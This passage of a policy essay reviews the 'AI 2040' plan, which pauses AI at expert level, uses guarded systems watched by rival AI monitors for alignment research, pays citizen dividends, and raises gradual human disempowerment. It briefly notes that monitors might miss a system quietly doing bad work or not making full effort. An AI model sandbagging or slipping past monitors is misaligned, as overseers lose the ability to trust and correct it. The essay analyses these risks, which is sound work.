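*AI 2040* also relies on later AI systems to solve alignment. In the mid-2030s, companies would pause AI development once systems matched the best human experts, then spend years using those systems for research. The systems would work inside heavily guarded data centres, and AI from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report suspicious behaviour to people. This is a more careful form of delegation than Shulman and Shah described. After GPT-6 Astra, though, it is harder to assume that monitors would notice a system quietly doing bad work, so better tests of whether systems are making a full effort should come before the pause.

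The plan does less about slow failure. As AI takes over most office work, governments would pay each citizen a dividend, which in Alexander's account rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. People would be rich, but they would depend on the state in the way Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Around 2040, governments would also give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people kept control of ordinary policy. If human influence had shrunk unnoticed by then, that control might have little effect. Someone would have to start measuring human influence well before the dividend began.

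Researchers who worry about slow failure also want people to start now. CBS News reports that one of them calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem". The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, repeated to Wiblin in 2025 that aligning AI would not be enough. If he is right, governments that put all their early effort into alignment and chip monitoring would be preparing for the wrong failure.

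It is much less clear what they should do instead. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks the problem may be very important, but says it's unclear what anyone could do about it and wants more people to help clarify it. That work is what Ord calls course setting, which loses value with every year of delay. It is also cheap, since a few dozen economists, political scientists and statisticians could spend two years working out which losses of influence would be hardest to reverse. Governments could wait for their answer before paying for anything as expensive as a national reserve of claims adjusters.
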